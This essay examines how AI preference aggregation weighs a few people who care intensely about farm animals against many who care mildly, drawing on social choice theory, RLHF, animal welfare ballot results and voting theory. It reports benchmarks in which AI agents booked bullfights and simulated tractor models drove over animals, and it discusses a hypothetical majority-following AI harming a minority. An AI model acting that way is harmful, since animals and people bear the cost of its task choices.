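# When a few care a lot about animals and most care a little: how AI preference aggregation weighs the two

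## The problem and a worked case

Preference aggregation means turning what many people want into one choice, as elections, committees and juries do. Social choice theory, the field that studies it, took its modern form in the 1950s. Developers of AI systems aggregate preferences too, because a system built to follow human preferences has to do something when those preferences conflict. Part of the difficulty is that people differ in how strongly they care as well as in what they want. For example, a few people care intensely about how farm animals are treated, and most care mildly or not at all.

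An AI system orders food for canteens that feed 100 people, and somebody has to decide whether it buys cage-free eggs by default. Ten of the 100 are animal advocates, who would each gain 10 units if it did. The other 90 would each lose 0.5, perhaps because lunch would cost a little more. The advocates' total gain of 100 exceeds the others' total loss of 45, but a vote would go 90 to 10 against cage-free eggs. The problem is deciding which group should get its way.

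Letting ten people decide what ninety others pay for lunch sounds wrong, but so does letting the ninety, who each have very little at stake, block something that matters twenty times as much to each advocate. A lot depends on what the units are and whether anyone could measure them. The egg case assumes that a unit is the same size for everybody, that everyone reports honestly, and that there are only two options. An actual developer can't count on any of these.

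### What the numbers stand for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". Preference intensity is how much a person prefers one option to another. Ordinal data, such as a cross on a ballot paper, record only which option a person prefers. Cardinal data, such as the 10 and the 0.5 in the egg case, also record how much they prefer it.

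Economists have been suspicious of cardinal numbers, which measure how strong a preference is, for over a century. The older view was that people pursue pleasure, which comes in amounts. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure those amounts accurately, so social scientists should consider only how people rank their options. In the 1930s John Hicks and Roy Allen wanted to remove cardinal utility from economics altogether. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, brought back strength of preference by showing how to build a numerical scale from a person's preferences over gambles. If someone is indifferent between a plain lunch for certain and a coin flip between a good lunch and no lunch, the plain lunch sits halfway between the other two on that person's scale.

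The trouble is that such a scale belongs to one person. Its zero and its unit are arbitrary, like those of a thermometer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* puts this formally. Let W_i(x) be a number for how well person i fares under option x. If welfare is cardinal but not comparable between people, then replacing every W_i(x) with

a_i · W_i(x) + b_i

changes nothing of substance, where a_i is any positive number and may differ from one person to the next. Now apply this to the egg case and multiply the numbers of each of the ninety by ten. Each of them still ranks everything as before, and still cares about eggs in the same proportion to everything else in life. But each now loses 5 instead of 0.5, and together they lose 450, far more than the advocates gain. To forbid that move, one has to assume that a is the same number for everybody, and no amount of watching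 one person choose can establish it.

This problem is worse when there are only two options. One person's scale then adds no information beyond their ranking, because any positive number can represent the distance between the options. An advocate's 10 has meaning only in comparison with other things the advocate wants or with other people's gains and losses.

If welfare is felt pleasure, it is hard to compare between people because each person has access only to their own. If it is the satisfaction of desires, one could put everyone on a common scale by treating their most preferred outcomes as equal and their least preferred outcomes as equal. The encyclopedia draws on the philosopher Daniel Hausman for the worry that this makes comparison possible but unfair, since someone content with cheap food would count as no better off than someone whom only caviar will satisfy. The advocates are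 a bit like the caviar eater in being harder to please than the people around them, but what they want is not for their own consumption.

That difference matches the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between personal preferences, for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external preferences, for how goods and opportunities go to others. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, notes that kindly preferences about others are external just as malicious ones are. An advocate's wish that hens not be caged is external if hens count among the "others", while the ninety's wish for a cheaper lunch is personal. Dworkin wanted utilitarians to ignore external preferences, but H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring them undercounts the people who hold them.

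The line between personal and external preferences is blurry. Chang points out that Dworkin never says what a "good" is, and that if the satisfaction of seeing others fare well is a good, every external preference turns into a personal one. The economist Amartya Sen also distinguishes sympathy, where other people's fortunes affect how one feels, from commitment, where they need not. An advocate may think battery cages a serious wrong without losing sleep over them. The egg case gives this advocate the same 10 as one who lies awake over the cages, though only the second has anything like 10 units of distress to relieve.

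### How preferences reach an AI model

The main way to train an AI on people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people, often recruited through crowdwork platforms, to pick the better one. They then fit a reward model, a second network that learns to give higher scores to the answers raters tended to pick. This usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance of picking one answer depends on the difference between the two scores. Finally, they train the AI to produce answers that score highly, commonly with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. In the egg case, a rater might see two draft orders for the same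 canteen, identical except for the eggs.

This procedure is usually justified as a way to find a shared truth rather than as a vote. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around that truth. That is reasonable when the question is whether a summary is accurate. When raters disagree about values, the single score settles the disagreement without anyone having chosen how to settle it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that raters are usually judging whether an answer is helpful or harmless, a narrower question than what they would want all things considered. An advocate asked which order is more helpful to a canteen manager on a tight budget might pick the caged eggs in good faith. The advocate's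 concern for hens would then be missing from the data, however strong it was.

The other route uses written principles. In Constitutional AI, a model critiques and compares answers against a list of principles, a "constitution", and those comparisons replace much of the human rating used in RLHF. Someone still has to write the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes gathering the public's preferences on Polis, an online deliberation platform, turning them into a constitution and fine-tuning a model on it. OpenAI has a document called the Model Spec, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and changed it in places where they did not. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution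 is itself a product of aggregation, so the problem remains when people choose the principles. For example, they must decide whether to include a line telling the system to prefer cage-free eggs when they cost little more.

### Why a default is a collective decision

A default applies when nobody asks for something else, and for most purchases nobody does. When one system orders for everyone, whoever sets the default in effect decides for all of them. This matters more as people hand their shopping to software. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that AI agents choosing products for people shift their choices substantially and predictably in consumer choice experiments.

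Travel booking offers a fairly close real-world parallel to the egg case. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier models on booking outings for users who sounded enthusiastic and never mentioned animals. In Seville, for example, the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. An agent choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. The best model avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the two worst 19%. Those low scores call for caution, because the researchers wrote the harmful option to be the closest match to each request, so a model that followed the request literally would score badly.

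In the second half of the experiment, the researchers kept the users, requests and options the same and changed only the operator's instructions, from those of a neutral booking product to those of a travel company that says it favours outings good for people, animals and places. The instructions did not name any particular choice. The share of bookings that avoided exploitation rose in every model, by between 17 and 77 percentage points, with an average of 48. The researchers say part of the rise may come from general obedience to instructions rather than anything to do with animals. Either way, a few sentences from one company changed what many users would have got, without the users having a say.

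Conitzer and colleagues suggest that different groups could perhaps have their own AI systems instead of making one collective decision, just as a group that cannot agree on a restaurant can split up rather than drag a minority somewhere it really dislikes. This often works for matters of taste, but it helps much less in the egg case because the advocates' preference is external. If they had cage-free omelettes at their own table while the system kept buying caged eggs for the other ninety, most of what they object to would continue.

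### Animals enter only through people

The hens have more at stake than anybody in the canteen, but the numbers leave them out because they do not vote, rate answers or fill in surveys. Conitzer and colleagues suggest in a footnote that non-human animals, like small children, may need dedicated representatives because their preferences are hard to elicit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from among those a harm affects most directly, partly because such people tend to know more about it. Hens can't be raters, so someone who has not experienced the harm has to speak for them.

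The animals' treatment then depends on who expresses a preference and how strong it is. Suppose five of the ten advocates lose interest in the subject. The hens' lives in the cages don't change, but the advocates' total gain drops from 100 to 50. If the canteens served a town full of advocates, the same hens would count for far more. Aggregating human preferences can't by itself show whether caging is wrong, only that some people think it is.

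*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which almost nobody advocated for the animals. Nine language models drove tractors across a simulated farm to harvest corn. When a pig or a rabbit blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used two units of fuel from a supply with plenty to spare. All nine models avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor, nearly every time, so they understood the controls. One version of the briefing said that the crew's morality would count towards its score, but didn't define "moral". Under that briefing, five of the six models using step-by-step reasoning killed the animal in fewer than 6% of encounters. Without the references to morality, all six killed it in more than 84%.

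Even with the moral wording in place, adding four bullet points about how the tractor drives raised the kill rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 from 3% to 18%, and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 4% to 39%. This is a toy farm, and a model may disregard a pig on a grid when it would not disregard a real one. But here, how often the animals died depended on a few lines that a person had written or left out.

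At least ten people in the canteen will speak up, so the remaining question is how to count them. Six ways of combining the hundred preferences are worth applying to the egg case: majority rule; pairwise comparisons that feed a Bradley–Terry reward model; the utilitarian sum, which picks the option with the greatest net gain; ratings and the closely related measure of willingness to pay; quadratic voting, where casting v votes on an issue costs v squared credits; and bargaining, in which people spend limited influence on what matters most to them.

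## How strongly people care about animals: ballots, purchases and surveys

In the egg case, ten people care a great deal and ninety would rather save a little money. People may not actually divide like that over animals. Official referendum results are a good way to check, because millions of people have voted on rules for farm animals.

### Ballots on farm animals

American campaigners have mostly asked voters for minimum standards. *Cost-Effectiveness of Historical Farmed Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives* (Duffy, 2023) describes four statewide measures, all of which passed. Arizona's Proposition 204 (2006) required room for pregnant pigs and veal calves to turn around. California's Proposition 2 (2008) gave laying hens similar protection but still allowed roomier cages. Massachusetts' Question 3 (2016) also banned shops from selling eggs from tightly confined hens, including hens in other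 states. California's Proposition 12 (2018) combined a sales rule with a requirement that hens live cage-free from 2022.

Some people who voted No on these measures cared about hens at least as much as those who voted Yes. A former food safety official was among those who signed the official argument against California's Proposition 2 (UC Law SF, 2008). The three people who signed the official argument against Proposition 12 came from the Humane Farming Association, Friends of Animals, and Californians Against Cruelty, Cages, and Fraud (UC Law SF, 2018). They presumably thought the measure was too weak.

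Other campaigns have asked for much more. In September 2022 the Swiss voted on an initiative to ban factory farming. According to gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse September 2022* (2022), the official survey of voters after the ballot, the initiative would have held all farms and imported animal products to rules modelled on a Swiss organic label. Earlier that year the Swiss also voted on banning experiments on animals and humans, and the Swiss Federal Statistical Office records that no canton was in favour.

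In 2024, Denver voted on whether to ban slaughterhouses. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the ban would have closed one employee-owned packing plant and eliminated 160 jobs. Axios' *Election results* (2024) covers a proposal to ban making and selling new fur products in the city. Sonoma County, California, voted on whether to phase out large concentrated animal farms within three years (Ballotpedia, *Sonoma County, California, Measure J, Concentrated Animal Feeding Operations Initiative (November 2024)*).

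| Vote | Proposal | Yes | No | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, 2006 | Room to turn around for pigs and calves | 62% | 38% | Duffy |
| California, 2008 | The same, plus laying hens | 63.5% | 36.5% | UC Law SF |
| Massachusetts, 2016 | Similar rules, covering sales too | 77.6% | 22.4% | Massachusetts Election Statistics' *Summary of Question 3* |
| California, 2018 | Cage-free housing, covering sales too | 62.7% | 37.3% | UC Law SF |
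| Switzerland, February 2022 | Ban on animal and human experiments | 20.9% | 79.1% | Swiss Federal Statistical Office |
| Switzerland, September 2022 | Ban on factory farming | 37.1% | 62.9% | Swiss Federal Statistical Office |
| Denver, 2024 (early count) | Ban on slaughterhouses | 35% | 65% | Axios |
| Denver, 2024 (early count) | Ban on new fur products | 42% | 58% | Axios |
| Sonoma County, 2024 | Phase-out of large animal farms | 15.0% | 85.0% | Ballotpedia |

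None of the four American welfare measures looks like the egg case, since at least 62% of voters backed each of them. In Massachusetts, only 120,004 of the 3.4 million people who cast a ballot left the question blank, so few voters were too indifferent to answer it. But campaigners choose where and when to file a measure, and Duffy warns that they may have picked the easy wins first. A study that Ahles and Lusk (2025) registered in *Spillovers & Information Effects on Animal Welfare Voting Decisions* should help here, since they planned to ask about 2,000 people in 12 hog-producing states how they would vote on similar rules.

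Sonoma County looks more like the egg case. A committed minority backed the measure there and lost heavily. NorthBay biz's *Lessons from ‘J’ school* reports that about 37,000 people signed the petition to put the measure on the ballot and 36,268 voted for it. Opponents concluded that the campaign had lost support since the spring, but it may instead have found its supporters early and persuaded almost nobody else.

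The most recent results are more encouraging for advocates. Voters in November 2026 passed animal protection measures and rejected a constitutional right to hunt, according to the advocacy group In Defense of Animals (*WATCH the Victory! Animals Win Big as Voters Reject Cruelty*, 2026).

### Voting for one egg and buying another

Many of the Californians who voted to ban caged eggs through Proposition 12 were buying them at the time. Economists call this the vote–buy gap, where more people vote for a welfare rule than buy the product that already meets it. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) measured it by matching the Proposition 12 results in 18,837 precincts with 2018 sales records from 877 nearby stores. On average, 62% of a precinct's voters supported the ban, but only 15% of the eggs sold were cage-free. Cage-free eggs cost $1.37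 more per dozen.

It is tempting to conclude that the voters were hypocrites, or that they didn't understand what they were voting for. Vukina and colleagues argue instead that voting and shopping are different choices. In their model, each person buys a dozen eggs and dislikes the caging behind every dozen that anyone buys. Let λ (lambda) be how much a person minds one dozen caged eggs, in dollars. Let N be the number of other people buying caged eggs, u the value of having eggs at all, and p₁ and p₂ the prices of caged and cage-free eggs. Then:

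Value of buying caged eggs = u − λ(N + 1) − p₁

Value of buying cage-free eggs = u − λN − p₂

A shopper who switches to cage-free eggs removes only one dozen from the total, so switching is worthwhile only if λ is greater than p₂ − p₁, which is $1.37. A ban costs the same shopper the same $1.37 but removes everybody's caged eggs at once. Voting for it is worthwhile if λ is greater than

(p₂ − p₁) / (1 + N)

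With 1,000 other people buying caged eggs, that is about 0.14 cents. Someone who minds caging a little should therefore buy the cheaper caged eggs but vote to ban them, just as they might favour a tax to clean up a river without cleaning it up alone.

Vukina and colleagues assume that some people don't care at all and that everyone else's concern is spread evenly between zero and some maximum. With California's averages, their equations give a rough estimate that about 38% of people don't care and that the rest have a concern worth up to about $1.81 per dozen caged eggs. Across everyone, the average is 56 cents and the median is 35 cents.

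The even spread is an assumption, though, and it matters most for the people who care most. Sales figures can show that buyers of cage-free eggs would pay at least $1.37 more a dozen to avoid caging, but not the most they would pay. If each of those 15% would pay $10 more, cage-free egg sales, the vote and the 35-cent median would all stay the same. But the average would more than triple to about $1.80, and the 15% would account for about four fifths of the total concern instead of about two fifths. Votes and sales together therefore can't distinguish a population in which a few people care moderately from one in which a few care intensely, even though adding up strengths of preference gives very different totals for the two.

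The model is also hard to take literally as a measure of how much people care, though it is better at explaining why they vote Yes. Under its equations, someone who values getting rid of one dozen caged eggs at 35 cents would value getting rid of a million dozen at $350,000. Hardly anyone's concern grows in proportion to the number of eggs.

The evidence for the model is decent but not decisive. As the model predicts, the gap was wider in precincts where cage-free eggs cost more and narrower where more voters had registered with right-leaning parties, which the researchers used as a stand-in for not caring about animal welfare. The price effect was small, with a typical difference in price between precincts shifting the gap by about 1 percentage point. A typical difference in party registration shifted it by 11 points, but conservative precincts would probably vote No under almost any theory.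 The model's most distinctive prediction is that the gap grows with the number of people a ban covers, and a single statewide vote couldn't test that.

In an experiment described by Vukina and colleagues, Paul and colleagues (2019) found some support for two rival explanations: some shoppers wrongly believe they already buy cage-free eggs, and some people vote the way they think others do. They found no support for the public-good explanation. In an internet survey by Norwood and colleagues (2019), nearly 20% of respondents said they would vote for a law to tackle an issue but wouldn't donate towards it. This fits the public-good explanation, but it also fits the idea that voting is an easy way to feel virtuous.

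The gap between votes and purchases also appears on issues other than animals. In 1976, 64% of Michigan voters approved compulsory deposits on drink containers, at a time when less than 15% of the beer containers people bought were returnable.

### What people would pay

One way to measure how much people care is willingness to pay, the most they would give up to get something. Vukina and colleagues summarise several estimates. Norwood and Lusk (2011) used auctions with real stakes, which give people a reason to bid truthfully, and estimated a premium of 47 to 55 cents a dozen for cage-free eggs. Allender and Richards (2010) modelled demand for eggs and estimated 54 cents. Lai and Yue (2020) compared experiments with store records and found that the premium people paid for cage-free and pasture-raised eggs was significantly smaller in shops. One likely reason is that participants in experiments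 want to look kind in front of researchers.

These estimates are close together, and all are well below the extra $1.37 that cage-free eggs cost in California in 2018, which fits with most shoppers not buying them. But an average doesn't show how willingness to pay is distributed. An average of 54 cents could mean that everybody would pay 54 cents, or that one person in ten would pay $5.40 and the other nine nothing. The median is 54 cents in the first case and zero in the second. The distribution assumed in the egg case is even more lopsided than the second, since nine in ten people would be worse off with the cage-free eggs.

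Welfare rules also raise prices for people who don't care about animals. For Proposition 2, Mullally and Lusk (2018) expected Californian consumers to lose at least $25 million a year from higher egg prices, whereas Malone and Lusk (2016) put the loss at $400 million to $850 million. Vukina and colleagues give the state's population as forty million, so the loss is between about 60 cents and $21 per person per year. This is small for each person, as in the egg case, but the estimates differ by a factor of more than thirty. They also cover only what people lose as shoppers, not whatever they gain from knowing that hens live better.

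### How much it matters to them

Survey researchers can ask people directly how important an issue is to them. After the Swiss vote, gfs.bern asked 3,112 eligible voters to rate how important each question on the ballot was to them personally, from 0 to 10. People who had voted Yes or No on factory farming gave it an average of 6.7. Pension reform (8.1) and a rise in value added tax to fund pensions (7.4) scored higher, and a change to withholding tax (6.0) scored lower.

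| Importance rating | Factory farming | Pension reform | Withholding tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 7% | 2% | 5% |
| 2–4 | 12% | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 12% | 8% | 21% |
| 6–8 | 38% | 33% | 37% |
| 9–10 | 31% | 52% | 17% |

Only 19% of the voters surveyed rated the factory farming vote at 4 or below. If a minority cared intensely and the majority were indifferent, most ratings would be at the bottom of the scale, with a smaller cluster at the top. The survey doesn't split the ratings by side, so the 9s and 10s may include farmers worried about their barns as well as animal advocates. It also leaves out the 48% who didn't vote, who were probably more likely to be indifferent. Of the people who told gfs.bern that politics didn't interest them at all, an estimated 13% had voted.

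Of those who voted No, 45% gave as their first reason that current rules were enough, and 17% gave rising prices. Yet 48% of No voters agreed that factory-like fattening units, with up to 27,000 chickens or 1,500 pigs in a barn, were unworthy of Swiss farming. The Swiss government, in *Factory Farming Initiative*, had described the country's animal protection laws as among the strictest in the world, and 87% of No voters agreed that they needed no tightening. Many of these people seem to care somewhat about animals and to believe that the state has already dealt with the problem, so a system that recorded them only as votes against animal welfare would misrepresent their views.

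*Political Animals* reports a conjoint experiment run in 2025 by Faunalytics, a research group that supports animal advocates. American participants chose between invented candidates who differed in several ways, which let the researchers isolate the effect of each policy. A candidate who wanted stronger regulations to reduce the number of animals on factory farms could expect 61% of the vote in a two-person race, other things being equal. The figure was 70% among liberals, 58% among moderates and 55% among conservatives. Candidates who wanted to stop limits on animal numbers, or to give meat companies more subsidies, could expect about 40%.

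A conjoint result mixes how many people favour a policy with how strongly they favour it. If 22% of voters always picked the candidate with the stronger rules and the other 78% ignored the issue and split evenly, that candidate would get 22 + 39 = 61% of the vote. The result could be the same if every voter leaned slightly towards that candidate. So the experiment is compatible with an intense minority, but in that case the rest would be indifferent rather than opposed. The 55% among conservatives also makes it unlikely that mild opposition is the usual attitude, at least to a general promise of better treatment with no price attached.

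### Which questions resemble the egg case

Suppose the 100 people in the canteen divided as California's voters did on Proposition 12, with 63 for and 37 against. The 63 are the ten advocates, who each gain 10, and 53 mild supporters, who each gain, say, 0.5 from knowing that the hens are out of cages, even after paying for it. The 37 opponents each lose 0.5. Cage-free eggs then win under majority rule, by 63 to 37, and also under adding up, with gains of 126.5 against losses of 18.5. If mild support is the usual pattern for modest reforms, as the American ballots suggest, an AI system could often please both the advocates and the majority.

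Shopping records would give a different picture of the same people. An ordering agent that learned only from purchases would conclude that 85% of Californians' eggs should come from caged hens, and it would place most of the mild supporters among the ninety. Setting a canteen default is more like voting than shopping, because it decides what everybody gets. But the company running the system is more likely to have purchase records than votes.

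The rules give different results when advocates ask for something that most people would mildly dislike. Denver's fur ban is probably the nearest example on this list. Few people buy much fur, so most of the 58% who voted against the ban had little to lose personally. The advocates lost the Sonoma and slaughterhouse votes by more, but those votes are less similar because some opponents had a great deal at stake. If three of the ninety people in the egg case each lost 40 units because they lost their jobs, and the other 87 still lost 0.5 each, the total loss would be 163.5, more than the advocates' gain of 100. An intense minority on one side often faces an intense minority on the other, which the original egg case leaves out.

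## Majority rule and the intensity problem

Under majority rule, cage-free eggs lose in the canteen by 90 votes to 10. They would lose by the same margin if each advocate stood to gain 10,000 units instead of 10, because a ballot records which option a voter prefers but not how strongly.

Majority rule can also favour animals, as it did in the American ballots on animal welfare. When a few people care a lot and many care a little, political theorists call the conflict between them the intensity problem. They were debating it long before anyone trained an AI on human preferences.

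### May's theorem

The mathematician Kenneth May published the best-known formal argument for majority rule in 1952, in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. May considered a group choosing between two options, x and y. Each person's preference enters the calculation as +1 for x, −1 for y or 0 for indifference, and the group's decision takes the same form, with 0 for a tie. May then set four conditions:

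- Decisiveness: every possible combination of these numbers leads to exactly one result.
- Anonymity: if two people swap preferences, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if everyone reverses their preference, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if x is tied or ahead and one person moves towards x while nobody else changes, x wins.

Simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. To see why, suppose ten people want cage-free eggs, ten want caged eggs and 80 don't mind. Anonymity means that only the numbers on each side matter. If everyone reversed their preference, there would still be ten on each side, so the result would have to stay the same. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie. If one of the 80 then comes to prefer caged eggs, positive responsiveness means caged eggs win. They keep winning as the other 79 do the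 same, which produces the 90 to 10 split in the egg case.

Anonymity does not rule out intensity, because the utilitarian sum also treats everybody alike. If an advocate and one of the ninety swapped gains and losses, the total would stay the same. Reversing everyone's gains and losses would reverse the result, and a little more gain for one person would break a tie. The sum fails only decisiveness, because May's numbers don't contain enough information to calculate it. With ten people at +1 and ninety at −1, for example, cage-free eggs win the sum if each advocate gains 10 and lose it if each gains 4.

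Intensity is therefore lost at the start, when each person's preference becomes +1, 0 or −1. May's theorem is a strong argument for majority rule when only the direction of preferences is known, but it gives no reason to ignore their strength when that information is available.

### Dahl and the democratic theorists

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the classic statement of the intensity problem in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). In his central case, which Kendall and Carey (1968) quote in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, a bare majority slightly prefers one option and a bare minority very strongly prefers the other. Dahl thought that someone who is happy with majority rule when both sides care equally might find it intolerable here, and that probably nobody would defend the rule in every situation. He also blamed the American Civil War on intense preferences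 about what should happen in the western lands.

Wikisum's *Dahl*, an archived set of graduate students' notes on the book, records Dahl's answer that no constitutional or procedural rule can solve the problem, though many Americans believed that their constitution already dealt with it. He rejected both judicial review and the Senate's equal seats for every state as solutions. The Senate gives extra weight to people in small states, but a resident of Wyoming who doesn't care about an issue gets as much of that weight as one who cares passionately. Dahl thought that shared values protected minorities better than institutions did, because policies far outside those values rarely come up for decision. This doesn't help animal advocates much, since most people's values allow what the advocates object to.

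Dahl was probably too pessimistic about procedures. He showed that courts and senates don't track intensity, but other procedures might. Economists have since designed voting rules for this purpose, including storable votes, which let committee members save votes for the issues they care about most, and quadratic voting.

Kendall and Carey give the example of two couples deciding what to do after dinner. Three of the four hardly mind, but Mr Smith is exhausted and badly wants to sit and chat. Kendall and Carey observe that some theorists would find it obvious that Smith should have his way, because that is fairer and less likely to start a quarrel, but they themselves reject the idea that a strong preference should win just because it is strong. They also doubt that pollsters learn anything useful for a political system by asking people whether they agree strongly or mildly.

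Kendall and Carey care more about cooperation. A majority that overrides people who care a great deal may lose help it needs later, so a good political system lets each side correctly anticipate how the other will react. Smith's friends can do this because they are in the room with him. Kendall and Carey think millions of voters in an election can't be expected to do it, and they prefer a legislature whose members spend their days hearing competing demands.

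This is sensible advice for keeping a country together, but it shifts attention from how much people care to how much trouble they can cause. Advocates who threatened to boycott the canteen would get more than equally distressed advocates who kept quiet, and the hens could not make threats at all.

### When politicians side with the few

In practice, politicians often side with an intense minority. In *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action*, Hill (2022) shows that this can happen even when candidates want only votes and know that the majority disagrees. The common explanation, that lobbyists or badly designed institutions distort the public's wishes, is therefore not the only possible one. Hill also develops the argument in a book, *Frustrated Majorities* (2022).

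Hill's model has two candidates and three voters, two of whom want one policy and one of whom wants the other. Each voter cares either a little (an intensity of 1) or a lot (an intensity above 2). Other things also affect votes, such as a candidate's personality, and Hill represents them with a random number for each voter. A policy promise therefore makes a vote more or less likely without settling it, and it changes the odds more for voters who care more. A candidate does best to side with the lone voter when

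intensity of the lone voter ≥ combined intensity of the other two

If the same reasoning applied directly to the egg case, a candidate would compare the advocates' 100 with the others' 45 and promise cage-free eggs. The election would then produce the same result as the utilitarian sum, even though each person had one vote.

But this effect is limited because each advocate has only one vote. Suppose both candidates start by promising caged eggs, so each has an even chance of getting any vote, and then one switches. If the random influences range from −10 to +10 units, each of the ten advocates becomes certain to vote for the switcher, a gain of half a vote each and five in total. Each of the other ninety voters becomes 2.5 percentage points less likely to do so, a loss of 2.25 votes, so the candidate gains votes overall by switching. If the random influences range only from −2 to +2, the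 switcher still gains five votes from the advocates but loses 11.25 from the others, so the candidate stays with the majority. In that case, as in a referendum, the result would be the same even if the advocates cared a thousand times more.

Candidates also can't see how much people care. In Hill's account, voters show them through actions that take money, time or effort, such as donating, volunteering or going to rallies. Someone who gains 1 unit from a policy won't give up more than 1 unit to get it, so anyone who does must care more than that. Hill finds several stable patterns of behaviour. In one, only the intense minority acts, which requires that fewer than about 30% of voters care intensely. In another, intense voters on both sides act, and each needs to give up less. Hill finds that this second pattern produces higher total welfare than a system without such signals, even after subtracting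 what voters give up, if intense voters care more than five times as much as the rest. The majority, however, ends up worse off.

The model's weakest part is its handling of large electorates. One letter among a million hardly matters, so each advocate is tempted to leave the work to others. Hill avoids this problem by assuming that candidates treat a group as intense only if every member acts, which no real movement could manage. Acting is also harder for some people than for others. A $100 donation is weaker evidence of intensity from a millionaire than from a cleaner, and a cleaner with no money or spare time may look indifferent. Hill also assumes that candidates know which policy each voter wants, but real politicians often misjudge this, partly because they infer it from the same letters and phone calls. The basic result doesn't depend on intensity being hidden, though, because candidates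 who knew exactly how much everyone cared would still sometimes side with the few.

A developer choosing a canteen system's defaults may face a calculation about customers similar to a politician's about voters. If the ten advocates would go elsewhere over caged eggs and the other ninety wouldn't leave over a slightly more expensive lunch, a company that cares only about sales might well choose cage-free.

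### In defence of counting heads

Majority rule has three big advantages over rules that use intensity. It gives everyone an equal say, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether an advocate's 10 and another diner's 0.5 are in the same units. With two options it is also strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. An advocate who votes against cage-free eggs can only make them less likely to win. If the canteen added up reported numbers instead, the advocate could gain influence by writing 1,000 rather than 10.

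Under majority rule, the advocates can also respond to a loss by persuading 41 of the ninety, which would win them the next vote by 51 to 49. Persuading people is a better use of their time than trying to appear more upset.

The political theorist Henry Mayo, whom Kendall and Carey also quote, was willing to let a lukewarm majority of 50% plus one overrule a passionate minority. He thought this situation was artificial and unlikely to arise, except perhaps with "alienated or permanent" minorities. That exception is a problem here, since equal say is most attractive when different people lose on different issues. Someone who loses over eggs because most people care little about animals will probably lose over chicken and milk too.

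Adding a third option removes the protection against misreporting. Suppose 40 people want caged eggs, 35 want cage-free and 25 want free-range, and caged eggs are the last choice of the other two groups. If everyone votes for their favourite, caged eggs win with 40 votes. If the free-range supporters instead claim cage-free as their first choice, it wins with 60 votes, a result they prefer.

One remedy is to compare the options in pairs. Cage-free beats caged by 60 to 40, and if those who want caged eggs prefer cage-free to the more expensive free-range, it beats free-range by 75 to 25. An option that beats every other one-on-one is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. A voting rule meets the Condorcet criterion if it picks such an option whenever there is one, and many theorists regard this as a basic test of a good rule. The criterion extends majority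 rule to any number of options, but like majority rule, it does not account for how strongly people hold their preferences.

### An AI that must follow the majority

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg considers a very powerful AI that bases its decisions on the wishes of billions of people and must meet the Condorcet criterion. Suppose 51% of them agree about everything and think it would be quite nice if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Hurting them beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so the criterion requires the AI to do it, even if each person in the majority gains a hundredth of a unit and each person in the minority loses a million. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a version of the criterion in which the options are lotteries over outcomes, but a lottery that is certain to give the majority what it wants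 still wins.

Real majorities rarely behave like this. One reason, as Cederborg points out, is that nobody in ordinary politics can suddenly start oppressing 49% of the population without risk or losses, and people who barely care about the oppression won't vote for a civil war. Another is that voters elect officials with limited powers, whom courts and other institutions can check. An AI strong enough to impose any outcome would remove the risk, and the majority would no longer have that reason to compromise.

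The example is deliberately extreme. It needs 51% of people to agree on everything, and if they disagreed about other matters, the minority could try to win some of them over with concessions. I would also be surprised if many people wanted to hurt half of humanity for a small thrill. But farm animals are already in a similar position, even though most people don't wish hens any harm and just want cheaper eggs. The limits that Cederborg finds in ordinary politics come from what a mistreated minority can do in response, such as starting a civil war. Hens can't do that, so these limits protect them only as far as people take up their cause.

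The replies to Cederborg's post are mostly about whether anyone would build such an AI. The commenter Seth Herd agrees that analysing these proposals is valuable, but he expects developers to build AI that follows instructions, because that is easier and because people would rather have an AI serve their own goals than everyone's. Cederborg answers that an instruction-following AI could come first and help to build one that acts for humanity as a whole. Another commenter argues that nobody can combine the values of thousands of people without deciding how to settle their disagreements, so the designers end up aligning the AI with their own idea of what is good. The egg case is an example, because a developer who chooses majority rule over the utilitarian sum has in effect chosen caged eggs.

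Some of the discussion concerns a stricter rule, which lets the AI make only changes that leave nobody worse off. One commenter imagines nine heretics, a fanatic who would like them tortured, and a button that can produce 20 cakes. Giving the fanatic 11 cakes and each heretic one leaves everybody better off, with no torture. Cederborg replies that among billions of people somebody will always refuse to bargain. Two believers who want the same ancient stones for two different temples would be enough to block everything. In the canteen, this rule would keep whichever eggs the system already bought unless the winners from a switch compensated the losers, because a switch in either direction makes somebody worse off.

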